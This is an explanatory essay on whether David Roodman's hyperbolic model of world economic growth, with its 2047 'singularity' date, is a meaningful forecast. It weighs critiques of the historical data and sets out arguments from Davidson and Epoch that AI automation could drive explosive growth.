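# The debate since 2021 over AI, explosive economic growth and David Roodman's 2047 date

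## What is the hyperbolic-growth argument, and how good is the historical data behind it?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In 2019 it was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice the level of 2000. In antiquity, doubling took many centuries, sometimes millennia. A conventional forecast for this century is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up with rich ones. A rival view draws on the past 12,000 years, over which growth has tended to speed up as the economy got bigger. On this view, growth could well speed up again, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence.

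The best-known version dates from June 2020, when David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fitted a curve of accelerating growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, a result Roodman did not take literally. In this debate, "explosive growth" means that gross world product (GWP) grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. People who cite Roodman's work often conflate the claim that past growth can be used to predict when explosive growth will occur with the claim that AI able to replace human labour could cause it, whatever the historical curve looks like. The first claim depends on an equation and on guesses about how many people lived in the ancient world.

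### The equation

Write Y for world output and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where a and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is simply a, however large the economy becomes. That is exponential growth, with doublings at fixed intervals for ever. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with output and each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is hyperbolic, or superexponential, growth, and it has a strange property. An economy now growing at rate g reaches infinite output after 1/(B × g) years. Writers on the subject call that date the economic singularity. It is a feature of the equation, and nobody expects the event itself.

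If B is 0.55, roughly Roodman's estimate, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold (2 to the power 1/0.55). An economy that starts out growing at 1% a year takes about 91 years to make the first 3.5-fold rise, which leaves growth at 2%. The next rise takes 45 years, the one after that 23, and so on. Because each takes half as long as the last, an infinite number of them fit into 182 years. Growth passes 30% only six years before the end of that period. At a steady 1%, the same economy would be about six times larger after 182 years. A smaller B delays the singularity but doesn't remove it. With B at 0.1, the economy would take 1,000 years to reach it.

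The idea predates the current interest in AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, apparently tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

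The usual explanation concerns ideas. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but everyone can use the idea of a plough once somebody has had it. More people means more potential inventors, and each invention helps everybody. In a 1993 paper the economist Michael Kremer joined this to Thomas Malthus's account of pre-industrial life, in which extra output went into feeding more people and hardly at all into making them richer. People had ideas, ideas raised output, output fed more people, and the larger population had ideas faster. Kremer fitted the resulting equation to population figures and found a B of about 1, meaning a growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive. (The link from output to people gave way in the twentieth century, when richer populations began to have fewer children.)

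*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains the feedback to general readers with round numbers. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Because each input triples, output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth has increased from fourfold to ninefold per generation without any change in people's behaviour.

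Textbook models avoid this result by assumption. In the model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the economy cannot affect, and this keeps everything else growing steadily. When Roodman let them respond to output as capital does, the model almost never produced steady growth, and the inputs instead dwindled or exploded. This gives the hyperbola some theoretical support. But the theory shows only that acceleration is possible under certain conditions, so historical evidence is needed to establish whether it happened.

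### Roodman's fit, and where it fails

The technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explicitly models chance, which most earlier curve-fitters did not. At every instant, the simulated economy grows by the amount the equation gives, minus a little decay, plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects because an economy shrunk by a plague, for example, also grows more slowly afterwards. In one batch of twenty simulated histories, one took off by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

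Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median explosion year is 1527 in simulations that begin in 10,000 BCE and 2047 in those that begin from actual output in 2019. He had hoped that randomness would make explosion only a possibility, but in the fitted model the chance of never exploding is around 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is true, so it can't be used to predict what the world will do.

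The model fits well by one standard, since actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the fit for each already included the earlier part of the boom. The four observations since 1990 are all low, and the technical paper dates the shortfall from 1960. High and low results come in runs, whereas they would be in no particular order if the equation were right. In the full fit, a formal test rejects the hypothesis that the results are independent (p = 0.007).

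Roodman's fitted equation implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, but in his own data it grew by 2.9%. The curve is too low through the industrial revolution and too high in the present, the two periods with the best data. Its straightness on a graph depends a good deal on the ten thousand years before the industrial revolution, for which the data are worst.

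### Where the ancient numbers come from

The series opens in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion. That is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also supplies incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income dips between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death. Roodman points out that this conflicts with historians' view that European incomes rose after the plague.

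The table condenses his series. The growth rates in the last column follow from his figures.

| Period | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | Average growth of GWP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 168 | 400 to 467 | 0.04% |
| 1 to 1500 | 168 to 438 | 467 to 625 | 0.08% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 438 to 1,042 | 625 to 712 | 0.3% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1,042 to 1,793 | 712 to 1,543 | 1.4% |
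| 1913 to 1950 | 1,793 to 2,528 | 1,543 to 2,104 | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 2019 | 2,528 to 7,620 | 2,104 to 9,663 | 3.9% |

In the first row, population rises 42-fold and income by about a sixth. Ancient "output" is therefore a population estimate with a small adjustment for income, and it depends almost entirely on whose population estimate is used.

Roodman's population figures for every date from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The atlas accounts for 21 of the 36 data points in his preferred series. From 1500 he switches to Maddison, who also used the atlas to fill gaps.

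The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, a 2021 working paper that became a journal article in 2023, that most of that atlas's country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones were candid about this. They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma go back to 400 BCE, though the sources they cited were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. They set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. Between the years 1 and 1000, 35% of the countries in the atlas exactly double their population, which is implausible for real populations.

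The atlas is also old. Historians later worked backwards from the 1841 census, using records of births and deaths, and found that England's population shrank slightly between 1650 and 1700, while the atlas shows it growing by 0.26% a year. If the figures for a well-documented country in a recent century can be that far off, the figures for Asia in 1000 BCE deserve very little trust.

Two of Guinnane's other complaints are more technical. First, McEvedy and Jones rounded populations under a million to the nearest 100,000 and those above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. Their errors therefore grow with population, while the standard statistical defense of noisy data assumes that errors are unrelated to the quantity being measured. Second, they often inferred a region's population from the kind of economy they believed it had, so using their population estimates as a proxy for the economy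 partly measures their own assumptions about it.

Guinnane criticizes research that compares countries, while Roodman uses only world totals. The rounding therefore hardly matters to him, since 5 million people in a world of 190 million is under 3%. The circularity is a serious problem, though, because it affects the totals too. McEvedy and Jones defended their world figure for 1 CE partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. A number chosen to fit a smooth curve is not evidence that history followed one. Agreement with other published totals, which rarely differ by more than 30%, doesn't solve this problem. Roodman notes that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's work, and Guinnane adds that McEvedy and Jones matched their predecessors largely by construction.

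Roodman tested how much bad data could affect his results. He gave ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also cut all the early figures, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest and progressively less for later ones, and then raised them all in the same way. B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. This is somewhat reassuring, since a factor of 2.7 at one end is small compared with the 46,000-fold rise in output over the whole series. But the check moves every ancient figure in the same direction, by amounts that shrink smoothly over time. It doesn't test the effect of overestimating one century and underestimating another, which could determine whether growth appears to have been accelerating before the industrial era.

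Roodman's series puts world population in 1 CE at 168 million. If it had been about 237 million, population would have grown at a constant rate from 10,000 BCE to 1500, with no acceleration. That figure is well within the error range that Roodman borrowed for his weights, which is plus or minus 75% at that date.

### One curve or a few jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed an alternative close to a history of slow, roughly steady growth until early modern times, followed by a single great change. He reviewed the pre-modern data sets, including archaeological ones that use radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population, and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in an older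 book. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, his interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range comfortably includes both zero, which means no acceleration, and values that would give a singularity. He put little weight on the result because of the quality of the data, which seems right.

Garfinkel drew his positive case from economic history. He doubted that one equation with fixed constants could describe foraging, farming and industrial societies. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital. Farmers could, and they grew by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals, with almost no organised research. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and research laboratories. Robin Hanson had put an earlier version of this idea in mathematical form. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) described world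 output since two million BCE as a combination of three exponential growth modes, the first of them hunting.

Roodman's main objection, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to output, which means B = 1, Kremer's value. But any B above 0 leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel conceded the point and agreed that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis. He said he had started with B = 1 and never fully switched to B above 0, partly because the crude radiocarbon graphs could at best distinguish B = 0 from B = 1.

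Roodman's statistical tests decisively reject constant exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years, but Garfinkel did not believe in that either. He was comparing the hyperbola with a step change around the industrial revolution, and rejecting a constant rate does not help decide between those two. Roodman granted that growth "may be best seen as episodic". His remaining complaint was that nobody had written down a simple equation that produces episodes, or said what data would count against the episodic view.

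The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the same exchange. He argued that it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate exponentials, and that growth since 1500, where the data are better, did speed up over several centuries rather than all at once. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave Old World populations a one-time boost early in the period. But Christiano accepted the central criticism of the data. He thought the population estimate for 1 CE could quite possibly be off by a factor of two, which would be enough to invalidate any inference about growth rates before 1500. *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, finds "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating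 growth, and the ambiguity is substantial at least for the period before 1500.

The jumps view still allows for explosive growth. If growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, it could jump again. Garfinkel thought a forecast from that record alone should put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%. In Hanson's extrapolation, output in the next growth mode doubles in days or weeks. But the view doesn't predict when another jump would happen.

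The broad contrast between ancient and modern growth survives almost any correction to the data, including any plausible revision of McEvedy and Jones. If the figure for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, average growth over the next ten thousand years would still be between 0.02% and 0.06% a year, compared with nearly 4% since 1950. The path between the two ends is less certain. A hyperbola's date depends on B and on the growth rate the curve implies for today, and both come from assuming that one smooth curve runs through the whole record. If growth moved in steps, there is no single B to estimate, and the historical series can't be used to estimate a date.

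## Is 2047 a forecast, and how has it been quoted?

If one smooth curve runs through the historical record, 2047 is the median year in which simulated world output reaches infinity in Roodman's model, starting from its 2019 level. Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side (2031 to 2063), which is twice the median's standard error of 8 years. This range measures how precisely the data determine the median, not how widely the simulated explosion dates vary. It also assumes that the model's equation is correct. Roodman says in a footnote that even his fullest simulations leave out uncertainty about "the correct structure of the model".

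The technical paper contains several other dates. When Roodman used output estimates going back a million years, with annual figures after 1950, the median was 2060. Keeping only one figure per decade after 1950, the best-measured part of the record, moved it 19 years earlier, to 2041, a shift larger than the stated margin of error. Dropping everything before 10,000 BCE then gave 2047. Roodman "mildly" preferred this version because it begins after the birth of language, and because annual data may mix short-term fluctuations into the long-run trend. The same equation fitted to population alone gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For income per person, the fit is so poor that the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

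### Why Roodman did not believe it

Roodman's summary was that "good models of the past project an impossible future". The equation treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps, each spreading around the globe instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and with any delay the calculation gives very large numbers instead of infinite ones. Production also needs energy, and the supply from the sun and the earth's interior is limited.

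To see what such a limit might do, Roodman gave a simulated economy a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production runs down. The replenishment brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but then the resources collapsed and output fell to zero. Roodman hoped this was unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short. Still, growth in the model accelerates without becoming infinite, which fits his preferred reading of the explosive tendency as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory". He thought output might spike, plunge or follow a more complicated path, and that AI was the most plausible cause of a spike.

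A curve can fit the past well and still give the wrong end date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that a hyperbola may fit a process very closely until the process nears some upper limit, much as an exponential fits the early part of an S-shaped curve. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbola will have described most of the rise correctly and still be wrong about where it ends. Ord is discussing AI systems that help to build better AI systems, not world output, but the mathematics is the same.

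Ord also shows that growth can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity. Let f(A) be the speed at which a quantity grows when its level is A. The time it takes to climb from today's level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) between those levels. If f(A) is A to the power 1.55, as in Roodman's fit, the integral is finite and there is a singularity. If f(A) is A × log(A), growth still outpaces every exponential, but the integral is infinite, so the quantity never reaches infinity. According to Ord, a singularity requires the time for one turn of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. Roodman makes a similar point about slow adoption, and mentions a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can accelerate for ever without a singularity. The 2047 date therefore depends on the form of the equation as well as on the data.

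### Other dates from the same model

The same fitted model has also produced at least two earlier dates, which mark different events. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, reported that it gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, got about 2037 for "transformative AI" in a 2020 post, *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*.

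Kokotajlo used the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold. If it arrives in a given year, the world economy should more than double within the next four years. Kokotajlo used a ruler on Roodman's chart and found that output on the median path doubles between roughly 2037 and 2040, so he dated transformative AI on that path to 2037. From the chart's shading, he estimated a 10% chance of near-infinite output by 2037 and a 20% chance by 2040.

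He opened the post by writing, "I don't think we should use this model to predict TAI" (transformative AI). He thought forecasts such as Cotra's used more relevant information, but he found the model useful as evidence against the claim that transformative AI would be out of line with history.

Growth on Roodman's curve is about 18% a year ten years before the curve reaches infinity, and passes 30% about six years before. Anything that moves the 2047 date will therefore also move the dates for both growth rates.

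### How the date has moved

Kokotajlo's post also gives the dates that the model produces when it is fitted only to data up to a given year.

| Data up to | Date of infinity | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2029 | – |
| 1950 | 2045 | 16 years later |
| 1960 | 2020 | 25 years earlier |
| 1970 | 2010 | 10 years earlier |
| 1980 | 2014 | 4 years later |
| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
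| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

Fast growth after the Second World War made the predicted date 35 years earlier between the 1950 and 1970 cut-offs. A curve fitted in 1970 would have predicted infinite output in 2010. After 1970 the date only moved later. It moved nine years between 2010 and 2019, so the singularity stayed 28 years away. Kokotajlo compared this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away.

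He guessed that anyone who insists on using the model should move the median well past 2037 and widen the spread. Growth could stay below the curve for a long time, or something, perhaps AI itself, could abruptly end the slow period. That seems a sensible way to read the table, though it gives up most of the model's claim to predict timing.

Davidson's 2021 analysis explains much of the drift. The equation doesn't separately account for recent growth, so as the world gets richer without growing faster, the gap widens between the growth rate it implies and the actual rate. By 2020 the implied rate was 7%, while world output had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the richest economies by about 2%.

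Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. The model starts at 7%, so measured in doublings it begins halfway between the growth of today's rich countries and growth that would count as transformative. It also skips the slower half, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Davidson forced the model to start from slower growth and recalculated when it would reach 30%. Starting from 3.5% moved the median from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2% moved it to about 2110 when he scaled the growth rate down by the same factor throughout, and to between 2120 and 2140 when he used another method. The hyperbola alone provides a rough check. With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 7%, 3.5% or 2% in 2020 reaches 30% growth in about 2040, 2066 or 2105, respectively. These dates are somewhat earlier than Davidson's but follow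 the same pattern.

The 3.5% version is the fairer comparison, because the model describes the whole world and 3.5% is a world figure. Using 2% amounts to assuming that poorer countries have already caught up. Davidson put more weight on the adjusted versions than on the original, though he did not claim that either adjustment made the model better, and he noted that both could overcorrect if recent growth was unusually slow. Correcting the starting growth rate moves the forecast by three decades or more, so the forecast can't be much help in planning for the 2040s.

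Davidson's other objection seems more serious. In the old loop, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. By his dating, falling fertility has kept that loop weak since about 1880. AI could restore it in a new form if extra output paid for extra AI workers and researchers. But Roodman's curve extrapolates as though the loop were already running at its historical strength, so it can't show when AI will restore it. Davidson concluded that the model was useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but otherwise not very informative.

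### The number in other people's writing

Most writers who cite Roodman's result attribute it to his model and don't present it as his own forecast. Vox's *Future Perfect* newsletter said that Roodman "doesn't arrive at a firm prediction of the future" and quoted his remarks about instability. It did not mention 2047, and it put infinite or near-infinite growth within "the next few thousand years", which is about a hundred times too far away. The blog (Roughly) Daily also quoted the conclusion about instability. The episode notes in Podknife's *73. David Roodman*, for a podcast interview with him, compare infinite output to the infinities that appear in the equations for a gas when it condenses, at which point the equations stop applying and nothing in the gas becomes infinite.

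Other versions are shorter. Introducing Davidson's 2021 report on its blog, Coefficient Giving wrote that the model predicts explosive growth "a couple of decades away", with an exclamation mark, before explaining that the report would compare the model with other methods. One reader who commented on Roodman's post summarised its conclusion as "infinite explosion will occur before 2047 with 50% probability". As a description of the fitted equation that is accurate. As a description of what Roodman concluded it isn't, since he spent much of the post explaining why the equation must fail before then. (The reader was no enthusiast, and thought that Roodman had made a useful technical improvement to a curve that shed no new light on the future.)

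The 2047 date has also come up in retirement planning. *Singularity or Stagnation?*, a 2021 post by the financial advisory firm RHS Financial, uses the phrase "singularity ETA 2047". The post adds that nobody expects anything measurable to become infinite, and cites Davidson's much more cautious view that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. But it moves quickly from the economic singularity, the only kind Roodman's date refers to, to the popular sense of the word, in which machines overtake human intelligence and redesign themselves.

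None of these writers presents 2047 as Roodman's personal forecast. In this small set of cases, outright misquotation looks rare, and the more common fault is shortening the claim by omitting "according to the fitted model".

Searches for "singularity 2047" also turn up a prediction unrelated to Roodman's. In 2017, three years before Roodman's paper, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said that artificial intelligence would surpass the human brain by 2047. Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, reported that Son also expected a single computer chip to have an IQ of 10,000 by then. Futurism's *SoftBank CEO Promises “Super Artificial Intelligences” With IQ of 10,000* cited Son's date alongside 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Both predictions concerned machine intelligence, not world output.

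### The doomsday that passed

Von Foerster's hyperbola had world population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with just over 8 billion people alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also pointed out that von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way, so strictly the window stays open until 2032.

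Even allowing for that technicality, population has not followed von Foerster's curve. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under his formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993.

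Like Roodman, von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the infinity they had calculated. They wrote that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that they envisaged a "people-stat", some social, biological or ecological control that would keep numbers within bounds. Much of the actual slowdown came from people choosing to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for.

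*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), is the fullest recent check. It finds that human population growth was close to hyperbolic from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, only four years from von Foerster's date. Since 2000 the data have not followed that curve. Before 1700 the data fit a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130, so someone extrapolating from the record in 1700 would have missed the later curve's date by more than a thousand years. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which supports those who see separate eras in the record where Roodman fits a single equation. However, Yakovenko's earliest figures come from a database that relies heavily on old population estimates that Roodman also used, so the slower curve is much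 less certain than the later one.

Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion. This prediction is much weaker than his finding that hyperbolic growth has ended. He replaces the singularity with a formula that has its maximum in the singularity year, so the date of the peak comes from extrapolating a curve that population no longer follows. RHS Financial notes that the United Nations has projected a peak of just over 10 billion late in the century.

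World output has departed from its curve less clearly than population has, partly because poorer countries have been catching up. Roodman also points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and this one might too. But population followed von Foerster's formula for some thirty years after he published it, whereas output was already growing much more slowly than Roodman's curve implied when he published it.

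## Could AI make growth accelerate again?

World output may have fallen behind Roodman's curve because extra wealth stopped producing extra people. Davidson (2021) builds on that explanation in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to argue that AI could make growth accelerate again. His argument doesn't depend on the curve, so it could be right even if the 2047 date is worthless.

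Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a firm can spend its earnings on more machines. Labour was accumulable only until about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output then went into living standards and education, and growth in the leading economies soon stopped speeding up. Income per person there has risen by about 2% a year since 1900.

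Davidson uses semi-endogenous growth models to explain why growth held steady after that. In these models, research drives technology but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. The number of researchers did keep growing in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this explanation of the modern period is about 75% likely to be right. It implies that growth will slow as population growth slows, unless something other than people can do the research.

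The evidence that the old feedback operated is thin. Davidson cites Kremer's comparison of five mutually isolated regions, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 tries, which is suggestive, but the sample is small and the populations are guesses. Davidson also concedes that most papers on long-run growth favour a single change around the industrial revolution, and those theories give less reason to expect another acceleration.

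*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a blog post about the report, explains the AI half of the argument with laptops. A billion new laptops would make many workers more productive, but after ten billion, the next billion would hardly matter because nobody would be free to use them. If people could also build AI systems that do whatever a person does with a laptop, that limit would disappear and the old feedback could resume. This would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including advanced science, starting businesses and running factories.

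Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. This figure combines a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of over a third that it then causes such growth. His central estimate was about 25%, but he thought stagnation more likely, at about 40%.

### Epoch's argument from increasing returns

The fullest treatment since then is Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, revised in 2024. They base their calculations on estimates for the modern US economy and the price of computer chips, rather than extending Roodman's curve, though they do cite history as support for semi-endogenous theory.

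Their first argument uses two equations:

Y = AK^β

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Y is output and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology. K is capital, which here includes AI workers as well as machines. β describes returns to scale. When β = 1, doubling K doubles output. The left side of the second equation is the growth rate of technology, and I is research spending. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

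If K and research spending both grow at 10% a year, technology grows in the long run at λ/φ times 10%, and output at (λ/φ + β) times 10%. When the sum in brackets is above 1, output grows faster than its inputs. Reinvesting that output makes the inputs grow faster in turn, so growth is hyperbolic. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

A well-known study of US research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a λ/φ of about 0.32, so β need only exceed 0.68. Its true value is probably about 1, since a second copy of the economy should double output. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that estimates for the US economy are close to 1 or slightly lower. By the same sum, growth isn't exploding now because, without AI workers, K is only machines and buildings, whose exponent is 0.3 in the review's other calculations. Adding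 0.32 gives 0.62, well short of 1.

This is the best of the three arguments because it comfortably passes its test. But the test shows only that growth would accelerate, not how fast. If β were 0.7, growth would speed up so gradually that 30% a year might be centuries away. The result also depends on ideas multiplying everything else. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a stricter case in which technology must grow in fixed proportion to the other inputs. The return to research would then have to exceed 0.5, so 0.32 isn't enough.

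### A fast-growing stock of AI workers

The second argument assumes no technological progress, so A stays fixed in the equation for output, Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α). L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is all other capital. The exponent α is 0.7, roughly labour's share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu find that long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one average American's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests.

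They base c on the human brain. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated in a report that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the price of the H100, then the leading data-centre chip, that much computing power costs about $15,000, and the savings rate required by the formula is about 20%. Western countries have often saved that much.

The brain estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. At 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output. The 20% figure also does not include depreciation. If chips and machines lose 30% of their value each year, the required savings rate is 40%, which some East Asian economies have reached.

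The calculation also seems to leave out electricity, although the review's definition of c includes it. By the review's figures, a $30,000 chip does the work of 1.6 brains, or about $19,000 of chip per worker, and three years of power costs about the same. At $37,500 per worker, the savings rate has to be about 38%, even before accounting for wear. However, the review estimates that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. A decade of that would more than make up for both electricity and wear.

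Robots are a bigger gap in the argument. The $15,000 pays for something like a brain without a body, and the review notes that an industrial spot-welding system costs about $100,000. It leaves open how far mass production would cut such prices. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu estimated that roughly 30% of the US economy is work people could do remotely, and thought that automating only this work would probably not be enough for explosive growth. The argument therefore depends on cheap robots, or on AI systems that can design them.

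The calculation also assumes that a huge rise in demand for chips wouldn't push up their price. Erdil and Besiroglu say they don't strongly endorse its conclusions, but they treat it as evidence that explosive growth is possible even if AI never speeds up research.

### A one-off jump

The third argument allows for some tasks that AI never takes over. It treats output as a combination of many tasks, and a parameter ρ determines how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and scarce tasks act as bottlenecks. If people keep doing a fraction f of the tasks and the rest become practically free, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

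With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the factor is 100. In this case the tasks behave like successive stages of a job, and output depends on the total time they take. Automation reduces the time for nine-tenths of the stages to zero. The workers who did them move to the remaining tenth and finish it ten times faster, so the whole job takes a hundredth of the time.

A hundredfold rise is explosive only if it happens quickly. Growth would average 30% a year if the rise took about 17 years, but under 10% if it took 50. The formula also treats AI labour on automated tasks as unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so chip production would have to grow enormously first.

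They support ρ = −1 with published estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, but the model depends on how easily one task replaces another. They rate this argument below the other two.

### The nine objections

The review then considers nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen. It rates how likely each is to prevent such growth, using "unlikely" for 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

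| Objection | Main reply in the review | Chance of blocking explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules would have to hold worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | About 100 times more land could be built on | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | 30–40 years is the slowest likely pace, and the last tasks add most | Unlikely |
| Unreliable or misaligned AI | Many tasks would have to stay with people | Unlikely |
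| Research harder than expected | The second argument needs no new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Growth missing from the statistics | Errors would have to be large and all in one direction | Unlikely |
| Preference for human-made goods | Too few tasks depend on it | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Limits set by physics | People use about 0.01% of the energy reaching Earth | Very unlikely |

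Two of Erdil and Besiroglu's replies are hard to reconcile. In their reply on unreliable AI, they accept that growth might well stay below 30% a year if people still did a quarter of tasks and σ were 1/3. In their reply on human preferences, they use the same two numbers to calculate an eightfold rise in output, and say this would be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how fast output rises, because an eightfold rise amounts to 30% growth a year only if it takes less than eight years.

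Each of the nine risks is small, but together they add up to a large one. If they were independent, the ratings would imply a chance of between 9% and 57% that none of them blocks explosive growth, and about 24% at the midpoints. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true chance is higher because the risks tend to occur together. If large numbers of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks, and if they can't get around one, they may well fail at others. Several objections also require a low σ, so they would tend to hold or fail together. The reasoning is sound, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't calculate how much the risks overlap, so their final odds are based on judgement.

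### What the even odds refer to

In the review's discussion section, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66% on their scale, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century. AGI here means AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy. Under the same condition, they call any figure below 20% unreasonably low.

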